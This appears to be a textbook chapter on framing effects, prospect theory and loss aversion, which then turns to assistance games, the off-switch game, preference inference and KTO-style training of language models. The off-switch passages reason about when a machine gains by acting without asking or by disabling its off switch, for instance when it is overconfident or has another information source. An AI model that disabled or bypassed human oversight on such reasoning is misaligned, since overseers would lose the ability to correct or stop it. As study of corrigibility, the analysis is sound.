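Ellsberg's participants avoided bets whose probabilities they didn't know. In the disease problem people know every probability, and their choice still changes with the wording. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked participants to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read how many people each of two programmes would save, and another group read how many would die:

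| Wording | Sure programme | Risky programme | Chose the sure programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Saved" | 200 people live | 1/3 chance that all 600 live, 2/3 chance that none do | 72% |
| "Die" | 400 people die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do | 22% |

If 200 of the 600 live, the other 400 die, so both groups chose between the same two programmes. Each person saw only one wording, so no individual contradicted themselves. But if the two groups were alike, at least half the people would have taken the sure programme under one wording and the gamble under the other.

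Psychologists call this a framing effect. It conflicts with expected utility in a more basic way than Allais's choices do. The axioms are about preferences between outcomes, on the assumption that describing an outcome differently doesn't change it. We could keep the rule by treating "200 saved" and "400 dead" as different outcomes, but then the utility function would no longer be about what happens to the 600 people.

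### Replications

Later studies usually found the effect, though at about half its original size. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) reports most results as Cohen's d, the gap between two groups divided by the typical spread within them. A d of 0.6 is roughly the gap when 64% of one group and 36% of the other choose an option, and the original result was about 1.2. Kühberger's first pooled analysis, in 1998, covered several kinds of framing studies with about 30,000 participants and found a d of 0.31. A 2018 update, which corrected for unpublished failures to find the effect, found 0.52. The Many Labs project, which ran the disease problem itself in 36 samples, found 0.60.

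The percentages give a better sense of what this means. *Online panels in social science research* compared workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk with members of another panel who had passed a screening test:

| Study | Sure programme, "saved" | Sure programme, "die" | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | 72% | 22% | 50 |
| More than 40 similar experiments, pooled in 1999 | 63% | 41% | 22 |
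| *Online panels*, Mechanical Turk | 74% | 41% | 33 |
| *Online panels*, screened panel | 64% | 37% | 27 |

The effect also appears with numbers other than 600 and with stakes other than human lives. In 2022 DeKay and colleagues varied the numbers, the probabilities and the order of the options, and replaced the people with money, animals or crops. According to Kühberger, the gap averaged about 26 points and persisted across almost all of these changes.

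The COVID-19 pandemic made the disease problem less hypothetical. Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, gave it to 88,181 people in 47 countries and found a framing effect of d = 0.69. The effect was slightly larger among people who were more worried about the virus. But Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, found a gap of only about five points, which could be chance, when 1,000 Americans chose between ways of loosening COVID restrictions. Gaines's "saved" wording repeated that the 200 were out of "those 600 people", which may have made the arithmetic easier. Most other replications during the pandemic found an effect at least as large as Many Labs did.

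### "At least 200"

Only the risky programme is described in full. The statement "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, and some readers may suppose that a few of them will survive too. People who read it as "at least 200 will be saved" have a good reason to choose the sure programme, while those who read "400 people will die" as "at least 400 will die" have an equally good reason to avoid it.

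Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, describes an experiment in which participants reported how they had read the number in a similar problem. Sixty-four percent had read it as "at least", 30% as "exactly" and 6% as "at most". The framing effect appeared only among those who had read it as "at least". When the description also gave the fate of the rest of the people in the problem, the share who read the number as "at least" fell to 24%, and the wording no longer affected participants' choices.

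If this were the whole explanation, adding the word "exactly" should remove the effect. In another of Mandel's experiments, it reduced the gap from 32 points to 16, but with about 38 people per group, the reduction could have been chance. In *Exactly* (2013), Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated the test with about 98 people per group and still found a strong effect with the precise wording. They also report a colleague's classroom test using "exactly", in which 63% of 250 students chose to save 200 for sure, while only 25% chose to let 400 die.

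A complete description is a stricter test because it states what happens to everyone. Most earlier studies found that complete descriptions eliminated the effect. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, repeated the test with 1,697 Americans, enough to detect a small difference, and found that the effect persisted. The "at least" reading therefore seems to explain only part of the original result.

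This is also a problem for fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people reduce the numbers to a simple gist. "Some people will be saved" sounds better than "some or none will be saved", and "some will die" sounds worse than "some or none will die". When the descriptions are complete, both wordings mention survivors and deaths, so the gist should no longer lead people to choose different programmes.

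### Gains and losses from a reference point

Kahneman and Tversky's own explanation was prospect theory. In this theory people value changes from a reference point, often what they have now, instead of final amounts. Each further unit matters less the further it is from that point, whether it is a gain or a loss. Losses also count for more than gains of the same size, which is loss aversion. In 1992 the two psychologists gave the value function a formula and estimated its numbers from people's choices:

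v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x

v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88 for a loss of x

The exponent of 0.88 bends the curve, and the multiplier of 2.25 makes it steeper for losses. A gain of $100 has a value of 57.5, a gain of $200 has 105.9, and a loss of $100 has −129.5. Leaving probability weighting aside, a person with this value function would accept a 50-50 bet that risked losing $100 only if they could win at least $251.

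In the disease problem, the word "saved" sets the reference point at 600 deaths, so every survivor is a gain. The sure programme is worth 200^0.88 = 105.9, and the gamble is worth ⅓ × 600^0.88 = 92.8. The word "die" sets the reference point at no deaths. The sure programme is then worth −2.25 × 400^0.88 = −439, and the gamble is slightly better at ⅔ × (−2.25 × 600^0.88) = −418.

Loss aversion plays no part in this reversal, because the 2.25 multiplies both options under the "die" wording, and any other positive number would lead to the same choice. The reversal comes from the bend in the curve, which makes the third group of 200 survivors worth less than the first, and the last 200 deaths less bad than the first 200. On the loss side, the bend alone separates the two options by only about 5%. Probability weighting widens the gap, because with the 1992 estimates a 2/3 chance of a loss counts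 as only 56%.

The theory doesn't specify how wording sets the reference point. As DeKay points out, it has no rule for a phrase such as "400 people will not be saved", which describes deaths using the word "saved". If psychologists can choose the reference point after seeing people's answers, they can make the theory fit too many different results.

### Two people with the same choice

A person's reference point can also come from their situation. *Foundations of Computational Agents* borrows an example from Kahneman in which Anthony has $1 million and Betty has $4 million. Each must choose between ending up with $2 million for sure and an even chance of ending up with $1 million or $4 million. If they have the same utility function for wealth, expected utility predicts the same choice from both, because the possible final amounts are the same for both. With log utility, both would be indifferent.

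The textbook expects Anthony to take the sure gain and Betty to gamble to avoid a sure loss. The 1992 formula is less obliging. It gives Anthony's sure gain of $1 million a value of 1, counting in millions, and his gamble a value of ½ × 3^0.88 = 1.31, so he gambles too. But the formula does predict different choices if the sure amount is $2.5 million, which is also the gamble's average:

| | Value of the sure $2.5 million | Value of the gamble | Choice |
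|---|---|---|---|
| Anthony, who has $1 million | 1.5^0.88 = 1.43 | ½ × 3^0.88 = 1.31 | Sure amount |
| Betty, who has $4 million | −2.25 × 1.5^0.88 = −3.21 | ½ × (−2.25 × 3^0.88) = −2.96 | Gamble |

Anyone who maximised the expected utility of their wealth and was risk-averse would take the $2.5 million in either position.

Betty's choice is easier to defend than switching answers between the two wordings of the disease problem. She really would lose $1.5 million, and she may have a house and habits that depend on the money. The axioms allow her to care about this if her outcomes include what she had before. In the disease problem, the 600 people have the same history under both wordings.

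### The endowment effect

People also tend to want more for something they own than they would give to get it, which is called the endowment effect. In experiments that Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler published in 1990, some students received a coffee mug and named the lowest price they would accept for it. Others got no mug and named the amount of money they would find as good as getting one. In one version the median owner wanted $7.12 and the median student without a mug wanted $3.12, although both groups were choosing between going home with a mug or with cash.

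Prospect theory's explanation is that the owners counted giving up the mug as a loss. *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models* (2026) puts the loss aversion implied by such experiments at about 2.0, meaning that losses weigh about twice as much as equal gains.

*Foundations of Computational Agents* applies the same idea to jobs. The twins Andy and Bobbie are indifferent between a raise of $10,000 and 12 extra days of holiday a year. A coin toss gives Andy the raise and Bobbie the holiday. The company then offers each of them $500 to swap. Under expected utility they should both accept, because they were indifferent before and would be $500 better off. But if losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, and we ignore the bend in the curve, giving up 12 days is as bad for Bobbie as gaining $22,500 would be good. Bobbie would need $12,500 on top of the raise. Andy would need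 about $5,600, because the payment would offset part of the raise he gives up.

The twins may refuse to swap because of loss aversion, but they may also never have been indifferent. If they couldn't compare the money with the holiday, as the owner couldn't compare the Fabergé egg with the wedding album, an extra $500 need not decide the choice, and either twin could reasonably keep what they had. Willingness to trade also depends on experience. John List found in 2003 that ordinary visitors to a sports-card market were reluctant to trade an item they had just received, whereas experienced dealers traded about as readily as people with no attachment to it would.

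### How large loss aversion is

The figure of 2.25 comes from one study, and later estimates differ by enough to change what we should expect people to do. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) compares three analyses. The last column here shows how much a person would need to be able to win before they accepted an even chance of losing $100, if the value function were straight on each side of the reference point:

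| Analysis | What it covers | Weight of a loss compared with a gain | Win needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | 150 studies | 1.96 | $196 |
| Walasek, Mullett and Stewart | 17 studies | 1.31 | $131 |
| Yechiam and Zeif | Brown's data, only gambles with equal-sized gains and losses in no set order | 1.07 | $107 |

Yechiam and Zeif's figure was too close to 1 to rule out that people weighted gains and losses equally.

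The range of bets offered can affect the estimate of loss aversion. If an experimenter offers 50-50 bets with gains of up to $40 and losses of up to $20, a participant who has no firm view and accepts the better half of the bets will seem to give losses about twice the weight of gains. In *How to make loss aversion disappear and reverse* (2015), Lukasz Walasek and Neil Stewart showed that the apparent loss aversion shrank when the two ranges were equal and reversed when the losses had the wider range.

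But the list of bets can't explain every refusal. The 88% of Rotterdam students who turned down an even chance of losing €10 or winning €11 must have either weighed losses more than 1.1 times as heavily as gains or had some other reason to refuse. Many people probably have some loss aversion, but the evidence doesn't show that everyone weighs losses twice as heavily as gains for every amount and kind of good. A machine that assumed this when choosing for a user would turn down many bets the user would have liked to take.

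### How well the theories predict

Prospect theory usually predicts the direction of an average result but does less well with individuals. In the original disease problem, about a quarter of people chose against its prediction under each wording, and Kühberger notes that neither prospect theory nor expected utility specifies how much people should deviate from its predictions. Researchers usually test for a difference from an even split, which makes expected utility the null hypothesis. If they tested for a difference from the 100% agreement that prospect theory literally predicts, they would reject prospect theory too.

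Larger datasets make it possible to compare the theories directly. In 2021 Joshua Peterson and colleagues published *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, which analysed people's choices between two gambles in nearly 10,000 problems. For each theory, they trained a neural network to find the curves that best predicted what share of people would choose each gamble. They did not have to assume a formula such as x^0.88, so a theory could not predict poorly merely because someone had picked the wrong curve for it.

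With the best curves for each, prospect theory predicted choices better than expected utility did. But both theories assume that a person values each gamble separately and then compares the results. With enough data, a network that could use information about both gambles at once predicted choices better still. The researchers then found a simpler model that predicted almost as well, with two utility curves and two ways of weighting probabilities. The pair of gambles determines how much each contributes. So a person's apparent attitude to losses or small probabilities depends partly on the other gamble available, and no single value function describes it.

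Later models cover far more than gambles. In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues published Centaur, which they built by training a large language model on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly all of these experiments, Centaur was better than the psychologists' existing models at predicting the choices of people left out of its training data. It also predicted choices well when the researchers changed the story around a task.

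Accurately predicting people's choices doesn't explain them. A model could predict that 72% will choose the sure programme under one wording and 22% under the other without indicating which answer, if either, people would stand by, which is the more important question for a machine that acts on their behalf.

### Tastes

One answer is that the value function describes what people care about. Betty and Anthony choose differently because $2.5 million would make her miserable and him delighted. This explanation is plausible for losses that a person will feel, but it is much weaker for the disease problem, because the description does not change who lives or dies.

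A person could still switch between the programmes without making a mistake. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, give two reasons. The first is that people's preferences may be incomplete. Someone torn between guaranteeing some survivors and giving everyone a chance may have no overall preference, and the wording may determine which consideration they think of first. The second is that the programmes may be tied. Someone who counts every life equally has no reason to prefer either one, because both save 200 people on average. Ties can't easily explain everything, though, because the variations in the 2022 study included options with unequal averages.

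Their second reason is that a speaker's wording can convey information. People are more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it used to be full. A doctor who says that 85% of patients survive a treatment, rather than that 15% die, may be hinting that the treatment is better than the alternatives, and a patient who responds to the hint is using evidence. But McKenzie and colleagues accept that nobody has shown this for choices like the disease problem, where the same wording applies to both programmes.

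Kahneman and Tversky thought that people who noticed a framing effect in their own answers would want to avoid it. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues showed people both wordings of a slightly modified disease problem, one after the other. Among those who passed a comprehension question, 71% chose the sure programme when the wording was about lives saved and 55% when it was about deaths. About 20% switched in the usual direction. The participants then rated, from −3 to 3, how reasonable it was to answer the two wordings differently. The average rating was 1.3 among those who had switched and 0.1 among the others, and reading arguments for both sides hardly changed the ratings.

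This result is further from Savage's view than Nielsen and Rehbeck's finding on choices between gambles, where many people corrected their answers to fit the axioms. But participants in the two experiments answered different questions. Calling a pattern reasonable has no consequences for participants, and they may be reluctant to call their own answers unreasonable.

### Errors under complexity

Another explanation is that people find gambles hard to evaluate and make regular mistakes. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested this by removing the risk but keeping the arithmetic. A participant might value both a 10% chance of $25 and a "mirror" of that gamble, which pays 10% of $25 for certain. The mirror is a complicated way of offering $2.50, so attitudes to risk can't justify valuing it at any other amount.

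On average, participants valued the mirrors much as they valued the gambles. They behaved as if they were weighting probabilities and avoiding losses, even though the mirrors involved no probabilities and they could not lose. Those who showed these patterns more strongly for mirrors also showed them more strongly for gambles. If this is right, much of what economists have taken for preferences about risk is difficulty calculating what the options are worth.

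Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) replied in a comment on the paper that the instructions had confused people. Someone who mistakes a mirror for a gamble will value the two alike, whatever explains their attitude to gambles. Three quarters of the participants had made at least one error on the comprehension questions, and the similarity between mirrors and gambles came from this group. They also chose options that were plainly worse than the alternative 5 to 10 times as often as participants in previous studies. Among the remaining quarter, the typical participant did not show the pattern for mirrors.

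In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu*, Oprea (2025) answered that the result depended on using the median, which was a poor summary of such varied answers. He said that participants in the remaining quarter still showed the pattern on average. In a shorter reply, he added that in the paper he was asking what prospect theory describes, not rejecting it as a description of behaviour.

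Both sides' figures can be correct. If the median person values mirrors properly and the average is off, a minority must be making large errors. Complexity would then explain some people's choices well, but others' choices would need a different explanation. The experiment also can't show that everyone confused by the mirrors was also confused by the gambles, because gambles are much more familiar.

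### Sensible use of limited thinking time

An error in a single choice can come from a good way of making many choices. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply the idea of bounded optimality to people in an approach they call resource rationality. They look for the way of thinking that gives the best results after accounting for the time and effort it takes.

Consider a bet with a 99% chance of winning $5 and a 1% chance of losing $1,000. On average it loses $5.05. A person who judged it by imagining ten outcomes, each as often as its probability implies, would miss the loss about 90% of the time and accept the bet. In 2018 Lieder, Griffiths and Ming Hsu proposed that people instead imagine extreme outcomes more often than they occur. If the person imagines each outcome in proportion to its probability times its size, the $1,000 loss comes up two thirds of the time, and four imagined outcomes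 include it in about 99% of cases. The person should then give the loss less weight to correct for imagining it so often. With so few imagined outcomes this correction is rough, and on average the loss still counts for too much, but the person is much less likely to overlook it.

The bend in the value function may have a similar origin. Someone who can distinguish only a limited number of amounts does best by distinguishing most finely among the amounts they meet most often. Amounts far from the usual range then become harder to tell apart, for both gains and losses. In *Efficient Coding and Risky Choice*, published in 2022, Cary Frydman and Lawrence Jin found that people's risk-taking responded more to differences between payoffs when they had often seen payoffs in that range.

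Animals without language also show something like a framing effect. Kühberger describes an experiment in which one group of starlings learned to expect one food pellet and another learned to expect seven. Both groups then chose between a certain four pellets and an even chance of two or six. Four pellets were a gain for the first group and a loss for the second, and the groups' attitudes to risk differed in the same way people's do between gains and losses. A reference point learned from experience may help an animal judge what counts as good in its surroundings.

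This explanation is easy to overuse, because a researcher can make almost any mistake look sensible by finding some mental effort that it saves. It is more convincing when it predicts something new, as it did in Frydman and Jin's experiment. It fits the disease problem less well than it fits everyday bets, because working out that 600 minus 200 is 400 takes only a few seconds, and 600 lives are at stake.

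### What a machine should respect

The explanations imply different choices for a machine. Suppose an assistant manages Betty's money and must choose between the sure $2.5 million and the gamble. If her aversion to loss is a taste, her disappointment belongs in her utility function, and the assistant should gamble for her as she would. It should still consider how long the disappointment would last, since a person who gets used to $2.5 million within a year may prefer not to have risked ending up with $1 million.

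If her choice is a mistake caused by the complexity of the problem, the assistant should correct for it. It could calculate what she would own in each case, show her the results, and use the answer she gives after considering them instead of her first one.

Resource rationality supports correcting Betty's choice while respecting the aim behind it. Her shortcut suited a person with a few minutes to think, but an assistant that can examine thousands of possible outcomes has no reason to adopt it. The shortcut is still evidence of what she wants. If she exaggerates the chance of a rare disaster because overlooking it would be so harmful, the assistant should use the true probability and still account for her strong wish to avoid the disaster.

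The assistant won't know which explanation applies, and it may differ from one choice to the next. The assistant can learn something by asking the same question in two ways. If Betty's answer changes with the wording alone, neither answer is good evidence of her utilities. If her answer stays the same under every wording but depends on what she owned before, it more likely reflects a taste.

The assistant also has to word its question somehow, and the replications suggest that its wording could change the share of people choosing a sure option by 20 points or more. Describing both sides of each outcome removed the effect in one experiment by James Druckman, but it isn't guaranteed to be neutral. In Gaines's survey, people chose the sure option more often when the description mentioned both the lives saved and the deaths than when it mentioned either alone.

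## The assistance game: inferring the utilities of a person who does not maximise them

An assistant that manages Betty's money has to maximise her utility without being given her utility function. Researchers model this situation as an assistance game, in which the person and the machine share the person's utility function but only the person knows it. The machine maximises the expected value of that function and learns about it from what the person does.

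*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analysed a very small version of the assistance game. A machine can carry out a particular act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait. If it waits, the person either lets the act go ahead or switches the machine off.

Suppose the act is booking a trip, and the machine thinks the trip is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to the user. Switching off is worth 0. If the user would allow a good trip and stop a bad one, then

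EU(book) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2

EU(ask) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

and the machine should ask. It has the same reason as the cook who asked whether there was a guest: the answer may change the best act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a machine never loses by waiting for a person who always chooses what is best for them. It gains if it thinks the act might be good and might be bad. But a machine that regards being switched off as a random event, like a lightning strike, gains nothing by waiting.

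In this game the machine can learn about the person's utilities only from their decision. If it had another source of information, it might do better to disable the switch, consult that source and decide for itself.

### When the person makes mistakes

The usual way to allow for mistakes is the noisy-choice model, in which the probability that a person chooses option a is

P(a) ∝ exp(β × U(a))

The number β measures how reliably the person chooses. If β is 0, they choose at random, and if it is very large, they almost always choose the best option. With only two options, a and b,

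P(a rather than b) = s(β × [U(a) − U(b)]), where s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function s rises from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 when x is 0, so mistakes are most common when the options are nearly equal.

If β is 0.2, the user in the example allows a good trip 88% of the time and a bad one 23% of the time. Asking is then worth 3.7, which is still better than booking. If β is 0.05, the user allows a good trip 62% of the time and a bad one 43% of the time. Asking is then worth only 1.8, so the machine should book without asking.

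Confidence can also lead a machine to act without asking. If a machine is certain the trip is worth 10 and thinks the user would allow it 88% of the time, its expected utility is 8.8 if it asks and 10 if it books without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a machine with no doubt about the utilities should wait only for a person who never errs. It is sometimes right not to defer, as a car driving a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But an overconfident machine would treat an adult the same way.

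When the machine's belief about the act's utility follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

σ² × (average slope of the person's response) − |μ| × (chance that the person overrules the machine's best guess)

The slope is how much the chance of approval rises with the act's utility. The subtracted term is the machine's expected loss if the person overruled it at random.

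In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence, so designers can't solve the problem by making a machine as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty reduced the machine's usefulness more when it had more acts to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes a machine that is too unsure as willing to defer but too inefficient to be useful.

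### The game with Savage's acts and states

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon put the assistance game into Savage's framework, where people have preferences over acts. In their example, a clerk at an online shop can refund a customer at once, refuse, or ask the customer to send the product back for inspection. The states specify, among other things, whether the product is faulty and whether the customer is telling the truth. The machine estimates the utility of each act from the clerk's past choices. It then looks for an act that may be better than the clerk's own, and either carries it out, leaves the clerk's act in place, or lets the clerk decide.

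| | Machine has no uncertainty about the utilities | Machine is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Person never errs | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is always best |
| Person sometimes errs | Deferring is never best | Deferring is best if the uncertainty is large enough compared with the errors |

The left-hand column includes machines that are certain and wrong. An ordinary neural network that produces a single best estimate of each utility does not measure its own uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which a machine learned from 30 noisy choices. The machine never deferred when it used single best estimates, but it sometimes deferred with each of three methods that tracked uncertainty. If asking itself lowers utility, a machine without uncertainty will not defer even to a person who never errs.

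The machine in this version estimates the utility of whole acts without trying to separate the clerk's beliefs from their tastes. This avoids the distortion in Savage's example of Jones, who values a convertible more in a sunny summer. But a clerk who wrongly believes that most customers lie will rank refunds low, and the machine will learn that mistake along with the clerk's tastes. Benavoli and colleagues also accept an objection by Garber and colleagues that the guarantees can fail when the person and the machine have different beliefs about the world.

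They then add an instruction to shut down. If obeying it is worth a fixed amount of utility, enough unfinished tasks will outweigh it. If obeying is worth an infinite amount, all obedient acts are equally good and the machine can't choose between them. They therefore rank acts by obedience first and compare tasks only among equally obedient acts. This breaks the continuity axiom, because the machine will not accept even a tiny chance of disobeying in return for a better result. The rule suits a clear instruction such as "shut down", but applying it to "do not kill" would stop a machine from ever driving a car.

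### Learning from ratings

Working out utilities from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, a problem that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied in 2000. Economists have long fitted similar models to people's choices, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects the two fields. A utility function is often shorter than a list of what someone did, and it can guide a machine in situations the person never faced.

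Developers of language models apply the noisy-choice model to pairs of answers. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. The developers then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a number r such that

P(rater prefers a to b) = s(r(a) − r(b))

This is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which is the noisy-choice model for two options with β × U written as r. If 73% of raters prefer answer a, the difference in r is 1, and if 88% do, it is 2. The developers then train the language model to give answers with a high r, and penalise it for departing too far from its original behaviour.

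A machine can infer only the product of β and U from a person's choices. If it assumes the wrong β, its utility estimates are all off by the same factor, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. This error leaves the person's ranking of gambles unchanged, but it matters when a machine combines several people's utilities, because a careless rater will seem to care less than a careful one with the same preferences.

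The model also uses people's mistakes to infer how strongly they prefer one answer to another. Someone who never made mistakes would always choose the better answer, whether it was slightly or much better, so their choices between answers would reveal only how they rank them.

Raters appear to make more mistakes when they are forced to choose between answers they can't compare. A rater who values both kindness and accuracy may give kindness more weight one day and less the next. Benavoli and colleagues prove that such a person appears to the machine to make errors. A machine with no uncertainty would then have a reason to overrule them, although they did nothing irrational. In their model, letting the rater answer "I can't compare these" solves the problem.

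### Two firm preferences that look like indifference

Now suppose a machine watches someone make both of Allais's choices, taking the sure million (A) over gamble B, and the 10% chance of $5 million (D) over the 11% chance of $1 million (C). Under expected utility, A is better than B by the same amount, d, as C is better than D. If s now stands for the logistic function of β × d, the noisy-choice model gives

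P(A rather than B) = s

P(D rather than C) = 1 − s

likelihood of both choices = s × (1 − s)

The likelihood is 0.09 if s is 0.9 and 0.21 if s is 0.7, and it peaks at 0.25 when s is 0.5. At that peak β × d is 0, so the machine concludes either that the person is indifferent within each pair or that they choose at random, even though this person has two firm preferences.

The mistake affects other decisions. If the machine assumes that the person doesn't choose at random, and that winning nothing has a utility of 0, it infers that $5 million is worth exactly 1.1 times as much to the person as $1 million. It would then give up the sure million for gamble B if somebody added a dollar to each of B's prizes. It would also choose a 60% chance of $1 million over a 50% chance of $5 million, since 0.60 is more than 0.55. A person who values $5 million at 1.3 times $1 million would prefer the 50% chance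 of $5 million, with or without the probability weights that Tversky and Kahneman estimated.

More data of the same kind make the machine more confident in its mistake. If the person faces each pair ten times and always picks A and D, the likelihood still peaks at s = 1/2, but more sharply. Even at the peak, the model gives these 20 choices a probability of less than one in a million, so a machine that checked how well its best explanation fitted the data would detect that something was wrong.

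The machine could then try a model with probability weighting. With the 1992 weights, a utility of 1.3 for $5 million and a β of 100, the likelihood of the original two choices rises from 0.25 to 0.95. But the choices fit two interpretations of the weights equally well, and the machine still has to decide between them. If the weights are errors, it should remove them and choose B for the person, because B then has the higher expected utility. If they express a considered attitude to risk, as in Buchak's theory, it should choose A.

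### Why choices cannot separate wants from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function, which serves as the utility function, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The machine observes only the behaviour. For any reward function and any behaviour, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, such as one that produces the same behaviour whatever the reward function is. So behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function, and observing the person in more situations doesn't help.

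The natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation. Given a full description of what someone does, three explanations need hardly any more code:

- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and always succeeds.
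- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and always fails.

A realistic explanation also has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies, so it is probably longer. The argument for this last step is informal. But every explanation provably has a mirror image that is about as simple, with both the reward function and the planner reversed. For the Allais chooser, the mirror image would be that they hate money and are consistently bad at avoiding it.

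People routinely judge each other's wants and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation, and that a machine needs some of these "normative assumptions" too. Assuming that people do better than chance at getting what they want would rule out the money-hater. To decide between A and B for the Allais chooser, the machine needs a more specific assumption, such as that a choice is a mistake if the person would change it after seeing the conflict. Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, which let people correct choices that broke a rule they had picked, depends on a similar assumption. What people say about their choices is behaviour too, so the machine must also assume that they mean it.

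Inference is still possible, since every practical method assumes something about people's errors. But data can only test how well the whole model predicts behaviour. They can't show which part of a successful model describes what the person wants and which part describes their errors.

### What modelling the errors helps and harms

A machine that assumes people make no errors will mistake their errors for preferences. A driver watching a row of traffic cones may not notice a patch of ice and may drive over it. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) compares a model of limited attention with standard inference, which assumes that drivers notice everything. Standard inference could explain the driving only by adding a bonus for driving over ice. A car that acted on this explanation would steer towards the ice. Similarly, a machine that attributed customers'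 choice of low insurance deductibles to extreme caution alone would turn down good bets on their behalf.

Other models attribute odd choices to forgetting, as *More Than Irrational* (2025) does, or allow for people who are still learning what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) cites several studies in which modelling people's errors improved the inference, but notes that they all assumed the person's way of choosing stays fixed.

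The opposite mistake is to see errors where there are none. A doctor may give a patient a low dose because the patient looks frail, which the medical record doesn't mention. The dose looks wrong to a machine that has only the record. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions optimal. If a small change is enough, missing information plausibly explains the apparent error.

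In an assistance game, a machine that makes this second mistake is also less likely to discover it, because the more of a person's choices it attributes to error, the less reason it has to consult the person.

### Training on prospect theory

Some training methods for language models build in a theory of how people depart from expected utility. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which learns from single answers marked good or bad and doesn't need pairs. For each answer it calculates

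r = log (probability that the model in training gives the answer / probability that the original model gives it)

It compares r with a reference point z, roughly the average r of the answers the model now gives. A good answer has the value s(k × (r − z)) and a bad one s(k × (z − r)), where k is a setting. Training raises the average value. As in prospect theory, the curve is steepest at the reference point and flattens in both directions.

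The method uses little else from prospect theory. By default it weights good and bad answers equally, so it has no loss aversion. It leaves out probability weighting because people don't see the full range of answers a model could give. The "gain" is a change in the model's probabilities, not something the rater receives.

The researchers trained the same small language model in several ways on the same ratings, then tested each version on school mathematics and a mix of hard reasoning tasks. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular method, learns from pairs of responses.

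| Training | Mathematics | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 39.0% | 46.3% |
| DPO | 40.0% | 44.1% |
| KTO | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| KTO with one answer from each pair | 50.0% | 49.9% |
| KTO without the reference point | 49.5% | 49.0% |
| KTO with a straight line for the curve | 42.0% | 6.1% |
| KTO with good answers weighted twice as much as bad | 43.0% | 45.3% |

The bend in the curve mattered more than the reference point. But an answer to a mathematics problem is right or wrong however people perceive gains and losses, so these results are weak evidence that the theory describes the raters. Another explanation, from Ethayarajh and colleagues, is that the flat ends of the curve make training ignore extreme cases, many of which may be mislabelled. With k at its usual value of 0.1, an answer whose r is 50 away from the reference point has less than 3% of the influence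 of an answer at that point.

*Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) later adapted KTO to image generators. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapted it to language models that work by a similar process, and *MR-Align* (2025) adapted it to the factual accuracy of reasoning models.

In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) added probability weighting back to training. Training usually works better on fresh answers from the current model than on a fixed set from elsewhere. In their tests on following instructions, fresh answers led to win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high. When they changed the training to imitate the way people overweight extreme outcomes, the same fixed set worked as well as fresh answers. In mathematics, the change let them collect new answers up to 64 times less often without a loss in performance.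 The method needs answers that the original model was already fairly likely to give. Liu and colleagues also assumed, without measuring it, that people distort the probabilities of text in the same way as those of monetary outcomes.

Both methods are designed to capture utility as people perceive it. If a rater's perception is mistaken, a method that captured it perfectly would reproduce the mistake, like the calculator that copies its user's errors.

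### Preferences as the target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that preferences are the wrong target, even for a machine that could infer them correctly. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, and a rating doesn't record whether an answer won because it was kinder, more honest or better written. Some values can't be traded against each other on a single scale. Preferences also change over time and between situations, so it is unclear which ones a machine should satisfy. Expected utility theory also places no limits on what a person may want.

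Combining the ratings of many people adds a further problem. If 73% of raters choose one answer over another, the reward model scores it 1 higher, whether everybody slightly prefers that answer or 73% strongly favour it and 27% strongly object.

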